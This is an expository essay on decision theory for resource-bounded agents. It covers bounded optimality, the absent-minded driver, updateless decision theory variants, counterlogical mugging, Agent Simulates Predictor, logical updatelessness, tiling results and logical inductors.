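$$V^*(l,kM,n)\ \ge\ V^*(l',M,n)\quad\text{for every program } l' \text{ and every } n>n_0$$

Here *V\** is the program's worst result among environments of complexity *n*, and *kM* is the same machine made *k* times faster. Such a program may waste computation, but a fixed increase in speed makes up for it.

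This slack allows one program to handle many kinds of deadline. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. With the three procedures above, on a machine four times faster, it has an answer worth 0.2 after half a second and one worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, the best sequence has an answer worth 0.2 after 2 seconds and one worth 0.5 after 7 seconds.

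The definition assumes that more computing power can compensate for a worse program. That is reasonable in Russell and Subramanian's environments, which respond only to what the agent does, but more power can hurt an agent whose opponents reason about it. If two unbounded players know how many rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma they will play, their only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that they can mostly cooperate in equilibrium if each is a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states) and the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. In the simplest case, an automaton has fewer states than there are rounds, so it can't count to the last round and defect only then.

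### Charging for computation

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) reviews two ways of modelling an agent's computational limits. One, which goes back to Ariel Rubinstein, lets the agent use any program but subtracts a penalty from its utility for the program's complexity, such as its running time. The other, which follows Neyman, has no penalty for computation but restricts the agent to small automata.

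Suppose an agent is asked whether a number is prime. It gains $1,000 if it is right, loses $1,000 if it is wrong, and can pass for $1. If it could choose its program after the number was fixed, the best choice would be a program that prints the correct answer. One way to rule this out is to make the agent choose its program before it knows the number, much as UDT 1.1 chooses a mapping from inputs to outputs before looking at the input. About 4% of the numbers below 2⁴⁰ are prime, so if each is equally likely, a program that always answers "not prime" earns more than $900 on average without doing any arithmetic.

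Halpern and colleagues also give the agent beliefs about how long each program will run and whether its answer will be right. This requires them to include mathematically impossible states, in which a composite number counts as prime, because an agent with logical uncertainty can't rule these out.

The same framework can explain why first impressions carry too much weight. Suppose an agent has to guess a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It can read signals that are each more likely than not to match the bit, but reading each one lowers its utility by *c*. After *m* signals, a correct guess gives a utility of 1 − *mc* and a wrong one gives −*mc*. At some point the expected benefit of reading another signal is less than *c*, so the agent stops reading and ignores all later signals.

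For example, suppose each signal is right 70% of the time and costs 2 cents, and a correct guess pays $1. The best rule is to stop when one side leads by three signals, when the agent is about 93% sure. The agent then nets about 80 cents on average, roughly 2 cents more than if it stopped at a lead of two or four. Now suppose two agents use this rule, but one starts with a lean towards 0 equivalent to one signal. Both have access to the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. The agent with the lean stops after the two 0s and guesses 0, while the other reads to the end and guesses 1. If the first agent had read everything, it would have favoured 1 too. Halpern and colleagues use this to explain belief polarization, in which people who see the same evidence can end up further apart, even though each uses a sensible rule.

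Limits on computation also change which information is useful. Suppose a secret worth $1 million is in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. An agent that learns the first 20 digits learns nothing about the secret, so the standard theory gives that information no value. But an agent that tries one combination a second would need about 35,000 years to try them all without those digits, and 12 days with them.

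Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) object in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that penalizing computation leads to a regress. An agent that maximizes utility minus a penalty for deliberation has a new maximization problem, which is usually harder than the original and itself requires deliberation. I think this is a strong objection to an agent that tries to calculate the best trade-off between utility and deliberation each time it acts. It is weaker when a designer chooses the program in advance, because the program can then follow a simple stopping rule without working out why the rule is good.

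Their own model describes an agent that starts with a probability *Q(x)* of choosing each option *x* and changes it by deliberating. It ends with the probabilities *P(x)* that maximize

$$\sum_x P(x)\,U(x)-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far deliberation has moved the agent from its starting probabilities, and a larger *β* reduces the penalty for that change. If *β* is close to zero, the agent chooses almost as it would without deliberating, and if *β* is very large, it nearly always picks the best option.

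An agent can make this kind of choice by drawing policies at random from *Q* until it accepts one. The expected number of draws depends on the proportion of policies that are acceptable, not on their total number. One of Ortega and colleagues' simulations has a million policies, whose utilities are the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. About 5% of them have a utility above 0.9, so an agent that accepts any of these needs about 20 draws on average. An agent that accepts only utilities above 0.99 needs about 200. These averages would be the same for 10³⁰⁸ policies with the same distribution of utilities. But if only a handful of policies are good and *Q* doesn't make them more likely to be drawn, random drawing is as impractical as checking every policy.

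### Small automata and first impressions

Andrea Wilson used finite automata to model someone who must make one decision after a long run of evidence, such as a juror. The world is permanently either good or bad. In each round, the agent receives one signal, and there is a small probability that it has to decide. Wilson worked out the best automaton with *N* states. It ignores all but the strongest signal for each side, whereas an unbounded agent would use every signal. The states form a line from 0, where the agent is most confident that the world is good, to *N* − 1, where it is most confident that the world is bad.

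The automaton rarely leaves either end of the line. In state 0, for example, a strong signal that the world is bad moves it only with a low probability. If that probability is 1 in 100, it takes 100 such signals on average to move the automaton. Randomness therefore replaces a counter that the automaton lacks the memory to store.

Halpern and colleagues show how this can make the order of evidence matter. In their example, the world is bad, and two five-state automata start in states 1 and 2. Misleading early signals move them to states 0 and 1, respectively. Later signals correctly indicate that the world is bad, and the automaton in state 1 climbs to state 4 and decides correctly. The one in state 0 stays there and decides that the world is good. The order would make no difference to an unbounded agent.

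The best automaton for a changing world changes state more readily than the best one for a fixed world. Halpern and colleagues consider a world that switches between good and bad with probability 0.001 per round. A risky action yields 1 when the world is good and −1 when it is bad, while a safe action yields 0. The agent sees a signal only when it takes the risky action. The four possible signals have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 when the world is good, and the same probabilities in reverse order when it is bad. In its lowest state, their automaton usually takes the safe action but occasionally takes the risky one. In its other states it takes the risky action, moving up a state on the first signal, moving down on the fourth, and ignoring the other two.

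With five states, the automaton earned more than 0.4 per round in experiments, and with two states it earned more than 0.15. An agent that always knew the state of the world could earn at most 0.5, because the world is good half the time. Playing at random earns 0. As the automaton is given more states, its payoff approaches the maximum if the world changes slowly enough.

These automata resemble people in some ways. They explore occasionally and otherwise tend to stick with what they are doing, like the model that best predicted human choices in contests run by Erev, Ert and Roth. It is harder to conclude that people make the best use of a small memory, because the framework lets the modeller choose what counts as costly, and with enough freedom in that choice almost any habit can be optimal. Halpern and colleagues call for work on which cost models are appropriate.

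### The absent-minded driver

A finite agent may also be unable to tell apart some of the situations it faces. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a driver who leaves a bar and has to take the second exit to get home. The first exit leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0, the second is worth 4, and missing both means a night in a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one.

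If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by choosing at random at each junction. If he continues with probability *p*, his expected payoff is

$$V(p)=4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2$$

which is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a coin once at the bar and following the result at both junctions wouldn't help, because it only averages the payoffs of 0 and 1. With one bit of memory he could continue at the first junction, exit at the second, and get 4.

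Randomizing is useful here because the driver can face the same choice twice on one journey without knowing it. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an agent acting alone never needs to randomize if this can't happen. Randomizing would also help Dai's two copies if Omega didn't number them. They could no longer follow "1 to A, 2 to B", so the best they could do is each toss a coin, which would earn them an average of $10 in total instead of $20.

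Now suppose the driver reconsiders when he reaches a junction. He always passes the first, and reaches the second on two thirds of his journeys, so he believes with probability *α* = 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 that he is at the first. If he now switches to continuing with probability *q*, he seems to expect

$$\alpha(4q-3q^2)+(1-\alpha)(4-3q)$$

For *α* = 0.6 this is highest at *q* = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to the plan. But if he reasons this way at every junction, he continues only a third of the time, and his average payoff is 1 instead of 4/3. His belief would also be wrong, because he would reach the second junction less often. The only policy he would have no reason to change when he reasons this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an average payoff of about 1.19.

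The calculation is wrong because it changes *q* at both junctions but holds *α* fixed, even though *α* depends on what he does at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein consider an alternative in which the driver assumes that he will keep to the plan at the other junction whatever he does now. Exiting is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, conclude that the considerations at the bar and at the junction differ but that there is no paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning at the junction intuitive and don't choose between them, but they regard committing to the best plan as the correct norm.

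Dai discusses the dispute in a forum post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, and asks why the driver doesn't recompute the best plan at each junction and follow it. UDT does essentially this. The world program calls the agent's program twice, each time with a random string, and the best mapping returns "exit" for a third of the strings. The agent never needs the probability that it is at the first junction. Dai admits that this may seem unsatisfying, since the driver can sensibly ask where he is. He also points out that the approach of Aumann and colleagues can allow several policies when only one of them is the best plan.

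Planning is simpler in principle than reasoning at the junction, but it isn't always easy to compute. The driver's payoff is a polynomial in *p*, and in larger problems of this kind the payoff is a polynomial in many variables. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) shows that, conversely, maximizing any polynomial of probabilities can be turned into a decision problem for a forgetful agent. No fast general method for maximizing such polynomials is known, so forgetting can make the best policy harder to find even though it gives the agent fewer policies to choose from.

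### When the best program behaves like UDT

Bounded optimality is updateless in one respect, because it scores each program over the whole prior and doesn't change the score when observations arrive. This makes little difference to behaviour in Russell and Subramanian's environments, where nothing predicts the agent. A program with enough memory and speed would do best in those environments by acting as an updateful agent would.

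Suppose an environment can inspect the agent's program, and the prior gives probability *q* to facing Nesov's counterfactual mugging. A program that pays when asked then scores $4,950 × *q* more on average than one that refuses. But the instructions for recognizing Omega and paying take up memory that the program could use for something else. If that memory is worth one cent, the best program includes them only when *q* is above about 1 in 500,000. An agent with unlimited memory would pay however small *q* was. A finite agent may refuse in rare cases because the memory is more useful elsewhere, even though it has not updated on the coin.

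Limited memory can also make the best program act like UDT even when there is no predictor. The driver at one junction is much like one of two copies running the same program, and he does best by considering what the program will do at both junctions.

The best program in either case doesn't have to calculate expected utilities under a prior. It could be a lookup table or a few simple rules, provided that it takes the right actions in time. But it is hard to find, because a designer who compares programs one by one has even more candidates to search through than the 10³⁰⁸ policies. Russell and Subramanian expect learning to play a large part in finding good programs. They show that a learning algorithm outside the agent can produce a nearly optimal program in their simple setting, where the same kinds of problem keep recurring with fixed probabilities. They leave open what happens when the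 agent does the learning itself. An agent that has to choose its own policy, without a designer or a long run of similar problems, must do so with the same limited memory and time that it needs for acting.

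## Why thinking longer counts as updating

Under UDT 1.1, an agent chooses its policy before it looks at its input. This rule is incomplete for a finite agent, because such an agent also learns by calculating. Working out the thousandth digit of the square root of 7 changes its probabilities just as opening an envelope with the digit inside would. A designer can keep the envelope shut until the agent has chosen its policy, but choosing a policy is itself a calculation and may produce the digit. So an agent that thinks before it chooses has already updated on whatever it worked out.

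### A digit of pi in place of the coin

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) replaces the coin in Nesov's earlier puzzle with a mathematical fact. Omega looks up the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid the $100 had the digit been even. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for the $100.

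Let *q* be the probability the agent gives to "odd" when it chooses its policy. The stakes are the same as with the coin, so the agent pays if *q* is above 1/101. An agent that has done no arithmetic has *q* = ½ and pays, while one that has computed the digit has *q* = 0 and refuses. Both agents follow UDT 1.1 and ignore their input, and they differ only in how much they calculated before choosing a policy.

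When Omega uses a coin, there is a possible world where the agent collects the money, but there is no possible world where the 10,000th digit of pi is odd. A logically omniscient agent would know this before making any choice, so it would refuse to pay. The problem goes away if Omega picks the digit's position at random, because the random position then serves the same purpose as the coin flip.

Omega also has to work out what the agent would do if a mathematical fact were different. Nesov has Omega do this by editing the agent's program. Suppose Omega picks the 10,001st digit, which is 5, and the agent's program computes the digit and pays only if the digit is odd. If Omega runs the program unchanged, the program pays. So Omega replaces the result of the parity calculation with "even" and runs the edited program, which refuses to pay, so the agent doesn't get the $10,000.

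Dai objected in the comments that the result depends on how Omega does the editing. He asked what an agent would do if 0 were odd, and argued that such questions have no objective answer. If an agent knew Omega's method, it would rewrite itself to suit that method, so he concluded that no decision algorithm could be reflectively consistent across all such problems. Nesov replied that making 0 odd would mean changing much more of the program, but would still be the same kind of operation.

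Dai also described a version without this problem, in which Omega runs the agent's unedited program on an input stating that the digit is even. For the edited version, he suggested that an agent could pay without believing the digit might have been different. If its calculation returns "even", either the digit is even or the agent is the copy Omega edited. It can't tell which, so it should act as if it didn't know the digit.

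Vladimir Slepnev argues in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* that refusing to pay has a drawback. Suppose an AI can't yet compute the millionth digit of pi, and has to write a successor that will face Omega and have time to compute the digit. The only part of the successor's program that matters is whether it pays. Choosing "pay" is a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, and an AI that gives each an equal chance will take it. The successor must therefore pay even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. To behave like that successor without rewriting itself, the AI would need a permanent "logical prior", a set of weights on mathematical statements that it keeps even after it has disproved some of them.

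Nobody in the discussion knew what such a prior should look like. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), from a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one attempt to define one. It scores each complete theory (one that settles every statement) by the probability that it passes a randomly chosen consistency check. A statement gets the score of the highest-scoring theory that contains it. The attempt had trouble with the same counterfactual, what the agent would do if the digit were different.

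A commenter under Slepnev's post proposed settling the counterfactual by comparing the lengths of proofs. A false statement implies everything, so if the digit is odd, there are proofs of both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses." Omega would accept the shorter proof. This works when the digit is hard to compute and the agent's rule for paying is simple. But if the digit is easy to compute, the agent may lose the $10,000 no matter how willing it was to pay.

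Another commenter thought the agent should probably refuse, because UDT was designed for information about which possible world the agent is in, such as the result of a coin toss, and the digit instead tells the agent something about what the possible worlds are. Slepnev's argument doesn't fully answer this objection. It gives an agent a reason to pay only if the agent could have made the bet before learning the digit, which excludes an agent that knew the digit from the start. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, a later forum post that calls the puzzle counterlogical mugging, records growing doubt that any agent could be updateless in every case.

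### Agent Simulates Predictor

In the digit puzzle, calculation costs the agent money only if we count a payoff in an impossible world. Gary Drescher found a problem where the agent actually loses money by calculating. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, he proposed it on a private mailing list in April 2010, and Slepnev published it in May 2011. It is Newcomb's problem with an agent that uses UDT and can compute far more than the predictor, enough to simulate her completely. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, so she reasons from what she knows of its decision theory and computing power.

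1. To compare its policies, the agent works out what would follow from each. The predictor's reasoning is a calculation it can run, so it runs it and learns her forecast.
2. The agent now knows whether the opaque box is full. Since it has calculated this, it gives the same answer for every policy it considers.
3. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whichever forecast it found, so it takes both.
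4. The predictor can follow this argument without simulating anything. She knows the agent is powerful enough to take the first step, so she forecasts two boxes and leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent gets $1,000. A slower agent that can't simulate the predictor still treats her forecast as depending on its policy, so it takes one box. If she foresees this, it gets $1,000,000, and the first agent is $999,000 worse off because of its extra computing power.

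*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) works through two formal versions, using Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is strong enough to prove that whatever PA proves is true. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions brings $1,001,000, then for a proof of $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first action it finds a proof for.

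In one version, the agent searches ZFC proofs up to a fixed length. The predictor searches PA and fills the box if she finds a proof that the agent takes one box. The agent can prove that it takes one box exactly when PA proves that it does. From this it finds a proof that taking one box brings $1,000,000, so it takes one box and gets the money.

The other version swaps the two systems. The predictor's search now has the length limit, so the agent can reproduce it inside PA and prove what the box contains. If the box is full, the agent has a proof that taking both brings $1,001,000, and if it is empty, a proof that taking both brings $1,000. It takes both either way. The predictor proves this in ZFC and leaves the box empty. Here the agent has more computing power, but the predictor has stronger axioms. A commenter notes that PA can't prove ZFC is consistent, so one could argue that the agent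 is right to take both boxes. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves one-boxing would bring $0 and never finds a proof that it would bring $1,000,000.

People also dispute whether the problem is a fair test. In *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*, one participant says that being harmed by your own predictive power is "just life" among other agents, who may have reason to get rid of a player that becomes too rational. The participant suggests that a problem might be fair if the payoff depends only on the agent's choice or on predictions of it. By that standard, whether this problem is fair depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor would recognise a powerful agent that takes one box anyway, such an agent gets the million, and the UDT agent's way of choosing is at fault. If the predictor treats every agent above a certain power as a two-boxer, no choice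 can earn the million and taking both boxes is correct.

### UDT 2

Dai had found the same problem in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two UDT agents. Agent A must decide within 10¹⁰⁰ computation steps, and agent B has so many more that it can simulate A completely. While B works out the consequences of cooperating, it is likely to discover A's move, and if it does, it defects. If A foresees this and defects too, each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated.

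In a January 2011 message, which he later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, Dai suggested that A should rewrite itself as a program K. K simulates the original A and B, cooperates if both turn themselves into K within a time limit, and otherwise defects. B can still work out what A will do, but this no longer helps it exploit A. B gets 2 if it becomes K in time and at most 1 if it doesn't, because A then defects.

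UDT 2 makes this kind of rewriting the general method. An agent using UDT 1.1 chooses a mapping from inputs to outputs, while one using UDT 2 chooses a program to become and how long to think before becoming it. At regular intervals, the agent interrupts its mathematical intuition subroutine and queries it for the expected utility if its program *S*, on input *X*, becomes program *T* now, for every *T* it could become. The agent then becomes the program with the highest expected utility. One option is a program that thinks for another interval and queries the subroutine again, so the agent also weighs the consequences of thinking longer.

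Choosing only a mapping from inputs to outputs ignores the consequences of how long the agent computes. In a variant of Newcomb's problem that Dai proposed in 2010, Omega simulates the agent exactly for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and predicts "one box" only if the simulation has given that answer by then. The agent has 10²⁰⁰ free steps. If it uses them all and then takes one box, it finds the box empty, although a faster program with the same mapping would have found $1 million. In another variant with a million boxes, Omega spends 10¹⁰⁰ steps predicting which box the agent will choose and puts $1 million in every box except that one. The agent has 10⁵⁰ more steps than Omega and does best if its choice is hard to predict.

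UDT 2 also doesn't require the agent to ignore its input until the end. Dai's two numbered copies can still coordinate by both becoming "return A on input 1 and B otherwise". Each will do so if its subroutine treats that copy's change as evidence that the other copy makes the same change. Dai thought this a reasonable assumption, but it returns to the subroutine some of the work that UDT 1.1 had removed from it. He believed that UDT 2 also solved Agent Simulates Predictor and both of his variants of it, but he skipped the details. In the repost, he wrote that he was not very happy with the theory.

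### Logical updatelessness

In 2016 Garrabrant defined logical updatelessness, which means being updateless about the results of computations. An agent can't ignore every computation, since it is one itself, but it can ignore those above a certain difficulty. He gives the part of the agent that chooses the policy a strict limit on computation. This early stage chooses a policy that assigns an action to every way the harder computations might turn out. A later stage with more resources runs those computations and acts as the policy prescribes. The agent learns the results, but they don't affect which policy it follows.

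A single program can run all the harder computations and then return the prescribed action, so the early stage is choosing the program that the later stage will run. In the digit puzzle, an early stage that can't compute the digit chooses a program that pays, and the later stage pays even after finding that the digit is 8. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the early stage can't simulate the predictor, so it can choose a program that takes one box whatever a later simulation shows. If the predictor can work out that the early stage will choose this program, she fills the box. When nothing predicts the agent, the early stage can make full use of the later stage's computation. For example, if the agent is asked to bet on whether a number is prime, the early stage can choose a program that tests the number and bets accordingly.

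Garrabrant claims that this is the same as an older idea, "Son of X", the agent that an agent using decision theory X would rewrite itself into. For example, a causal agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem will rewrite itself to take one box if the predictor hasn't examined it yet, because the rewriting causes a favourable prediction. Garrabrant found Son of X unsatisfying to study because we have to work out what X would turn itself into to know what Son of X will do, and we usually understand the result less well than we understand X. If anyone had a good philosophical reason to like the result, they would probably have given it its own name.

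His argument for the identity starts with an agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself. While it is still weak, it chooses the program it will run when it is stronger. The stronger version follows a policy chosen without the results of the harder computations, so what the weak agent rewrote itself into is its own logically updateless version. The definition doesn't specify which decision theory the weak agent uses to choose, so each theory has its own logically updateless version. People often assume evidential decision theory for UDT. A causal agent rewrites itself into a different program, which still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made her forecast before the rewriting.

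Dai called the proposal the obvious next step and noted its similarity to UDT 2. He worried about how long to let the early stage run. If it stops too soon, its probabilities may be little more than noise, but if it runs too long, it learns facts it would have done better to ignore, and rival builders might race to have their AIs commit first. Garrabrant planned to leave the length as a parameter and look for results that hold once it is large enough. He conceded that this would not solve the problem, but thought it might show what a solution would achieve.

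Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their users intend, questioned whether any of this was urgent. He argued that if we trust an agent's decisions, we should also trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't trust its decisions, we are in trouble anyway. He accepted that a poor decision theory would do some harm in the short term, but thought it much less dangerous than failing to control what an AI searches for or learns from limited data. He also saw a reasonable chance that AI systems built for particular tasks would make the question obsolete. The usual reply is that strange problems, such as blackmail by a future superintelligence, have surprised people before, and an AI with the wrong decision theory may mishandle the next one before anyone can correct it. Christiano's argument is about what to work on first and does not address Garrabrant's identity claim.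 His point about trust also relies on the first agent being able to judge its replacement.

Nesov makes a more basic objection, that UDT is the wrong way to coordinate versions of an agent that are in different situations. UDT relies on all the versions running the same decision process, like identical twins who cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But versions with different amounts of computing power may not run the same process, and their problems may require different amounts too. He would give all the versions one fixed definition of what they value and let them bargain as unrelated agents would. He also points out that an agent that rewrites itself protects its concern only for possibilities still ahead of it at that time, and that it is even less clear how rewriting deals with uncertainty about calculations.

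Nesov said that we know cooperation is possible between unrelated agents. Dai replied that it might be possible, but that he didn't see how we know it is. Nesov had not worked out an alternative. The shared values would have to make sense in worlds with different physics and still cover all the situations an agent is not in, and he said he was "utterly confused" about how to achieve both.

### When an agent keeps its own decision rule

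An early stage that can choose any program might choose one that no longer uses UDT. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent would keep its decision rule. They say a property "tiles" if an agent that has it has no motive to change it over time. They believe their tiling results for UDT are the first to be published, and they call them mathematical sketches.

In the model, some of the agent's actions modify what it will do on other observations. Each of these actions has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, as when a robot only pretends to solder its own circuits. Every self-modifying policy is therefore equivalent to one that uses the counterparts and directly takes the actions the modifications would have caused.

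Demski and colleagues assume for UDT 1.1 that the expected utility of a policy depends only on its outward behaviour. A self-modifying policy is then worth exactly as much as one that behaves the same way without self-modifying, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent. The assumption rules out environments that reward or punish an agent for how it thinks, which would include Dai's variant where Omega stops simulating after 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Demski and colleagues also find the result unsatisfying because the agent chooses everything in one calculation, which leaves no later decision for it to trust. They want a result in which the agent can't predict its later actions and trusts them because of how it will choose them.

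UDT 1.0 is more suitable because it chooses one action at a time. But an agent using it can fall into coordination traps, such as asking for $10 when it could have had $20, which would give it a reason to modify itself to use UDT 1.1. Their second theorem rules out these traps by assuming that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as its own action on the same observation. Together with the earlier assumption about outward behaviour, this implies that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues criticize this too, because the agent's trust in itself comes directly from the assumption that it believes its own decisions are good.

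The third theorem makes the agent reason about its own rule. Suppose a robot is considering an action *m* that would rewire it to take action *c* tomorrow. Let *m̂* be the lookalike, *a* any action today that doesn't modify the robot, *b* any action tomorrow, and *b\** whatever action UDT 1.0 will select tomorrow. The proof runs

$$E(u\mid m)=E(u\mid \hat m,c)\le\max_{a,b}E(u\mid a,b)\le\max_a E(u\mid a,b^*)=\max_a E(u\mid a)$$

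The first step assumes that rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and then taking *c* anyway. The second step follows because pretending and then taking *c* can't be better than the best pair of actions. The third assumes that the robot expects its rule to do at least as well tomorrow as the best action it could name today, and that the action UDT 1.0 selects by itself is also part of the best pair. The last step assumes that the robot is certain it will follow UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which action it will take. The theorem also severely restricts self-modification. Each modifying action can change the response to only one other observation, and can't trigger further modifications.

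Demski and colleagues admit that the third step is demanding. The robot must know or overestimate how good its next choice will be before it knows what that choice is. The proof also requires probabilities about the agent's own probabilities, and the known framework for handling these is impossible to compute. None of the three theorems covers an agent that is unsure what its calculations will show.

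For that case they offer only conjectures. An agent's earliest beliefs about mathematics may be almost arbitrary, so it shouldn't follow them blindly. They model a better approach with a counterfactual mugging that uses a biased coin. Omega asks for $10 on heads and, on tails, pays $100 to an agent that would have paid. Every bias is equally likely, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If Omega considers what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the best policy is to pay only when the probability of heads is below 10/11. Ten practice heads in a row raise that probability to 11/12, so the agent should refuse. Suppose instead that Omega pays with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses it might have seen. For each sequence of tosses, agreeing to pay then adds an expected $50 times the prior probability of that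 sequence and costs at most $10 times the same probability, so the agent should pay no matter which tosses it sees.

So the best policy uses the practice tosses when Omega's reasoning does, and otherwise pays regardless. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its calculations the same way, using them freely unless it has a good reason not to. But UDT needs a list of possible observations, and it is unclear what counts as one when the agent learns by thinking. Demski and colleagues propose counting the agent's entire state of belief as the observation. The agent forms beliefs about more statements as it thinks, so a full description of its later beliefs is too large for its earlier self to have assigned a probability to. They describe an unpublished fix by Sam Eisenstat, which extends a logical inductor to cover these descriptions. A logical inductor is an algorithm that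 assigns probabilities to mathematical statements much as a betting market sets prices. They conjecture that UDT 1.0 would work in this setting if the agent's beliefs met some further conditions, but they have not proved it.

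## Choosing a policy early with a logical inductor

To choose a policy, an early stage needs reasonable probabilities for mathematical statements that it hasn't had time to check. Standard probability theory can't provide these, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Every statement implies a true one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and an agent that obeyed the rule would have to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets a weaker standard that a computer program can meet, and Demski's method of policy selection relies on programs that meet it.

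### Statements as shares

A logical inductor is an algorithm that sets a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical statement and revises the prices at each step. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. A separate, slow theorem prover publishes more theorems at each step. By step *n*, for example, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.

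A trader is a program that places orders to buy and sell shares at the current prices. The time it takes to produce its orders for step *n* can grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*, so it can run for longer at later steps but can't search through every possible proof.

Suppose a market always prices a certain theorem at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share at every step. If the prover publishes the theorem at step 10, the trader never has more than $5 at risk. After 10,000 steps its shares have cost $5,000 and are worth $10,000, and its profit keeps growing. Garrabrant and colleagues say that such a trader exploits the market. More exactly, let *Tᵢ* be the shares and cash the trader gains or gives up at step *i*. Let *W* be any way of assigning "true" or "false" to statements that is consistent, by simple propositional logic, with the theorems published by step *n*. The trader exploits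 the market if the set of values

$$\Big\{\,W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\ :\ n\ge 1,\ W \text{ consistent with the theorems at step } n\Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader's possible losses are limited and its possible profits are not. A market is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind exploits it.

A trader can profit even from statements that the prover never settles. Suppose the prover publishes "A or B" but can never prove either one separately. If shares in A cost 20 cents and shares in B cost 30 cents, ten of each cost $5. At least one statement is true, so the shares are worth at least $10. Traders could exploit a market that kept offering these prices, so the prices of related statements have to become consistent with each other.

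It isn't obvious that any market can meet this standard, because traders react to the prices. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A share then pays $1 if the price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and nothing otherwise, so they should sell. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, the market would have no safe price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between, and the market can choose that price. Their algorithm merges many traders into one, adds more as it runs, and at each step looks for prices at which the merged trader makes no trades.

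### Guarantees for the long run

If a trader can spot a pattern quickly, the prices must eventually reflect it. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for all inputs at once, and running it on input *n* takes 2ⁿ steps. Writing down "the output on input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" takes almost no time. If the market kept pricing these statements below 99 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the program to finish, collect $1 and then buy a share of a later statement. It would make at least a cent each time without risking more than $1. So for large *n* the price of the *n*th statement must be close to $1 by step *n*, long before the program finishes.

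When the truth of a series of statements looks random, their prices approach the frequency with which they are true. If there is no quick way to predict the digits of pi, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" at step *n* approaches 10 cents, and the price of "the *n*th digit is odd" approaches 50 cents. An early stage needs this kind of ignorance in the digit version of counterfactual mugging.

The logical induction criterion doesn't limit how bad the prices can be at any particular step. A market could price a published theorem at 50 cents for the first trillion steps and correctly from then on. A trader that bought one share at each of those steps would make half a trillion dollars, but that profit is finite, so the market could still be a logical inductor. *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper* argues that an efficient approximation might finish each step in a reasonable time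 and still never complete enough steps to give accurate probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their algorithm is impractical and that the known bounds on how fast its prices improve are poor. The algorithm also doesn't select which statements are worth thinking about, which an agent with a deadline would have to do.

### Two runs of the same inductor

An agent could run a logical inductor for as long as time allows and take the action with the highest expected utility at the final prices. In the digit puzzle, this agent has computed the digit by the time it chooses, so it refuses to pay. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists this inability to be updateless about computations as one of the two obstacles. The other is that the agent needs sensible expectations about actions it doesn't take.

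Hiding the theorems from the inductor doesn't help. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that a short program generates the digits of pi, so a powerful inductor given a long run of them will predict the later ones even if the string isn't labeled as pi. The agent therefore has to limit how long the inductor runs as well as what data it receives. Unlike policy selection, the method in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* assumes a trustworthy theory of what would have happened if the agent had followed a different strategy.

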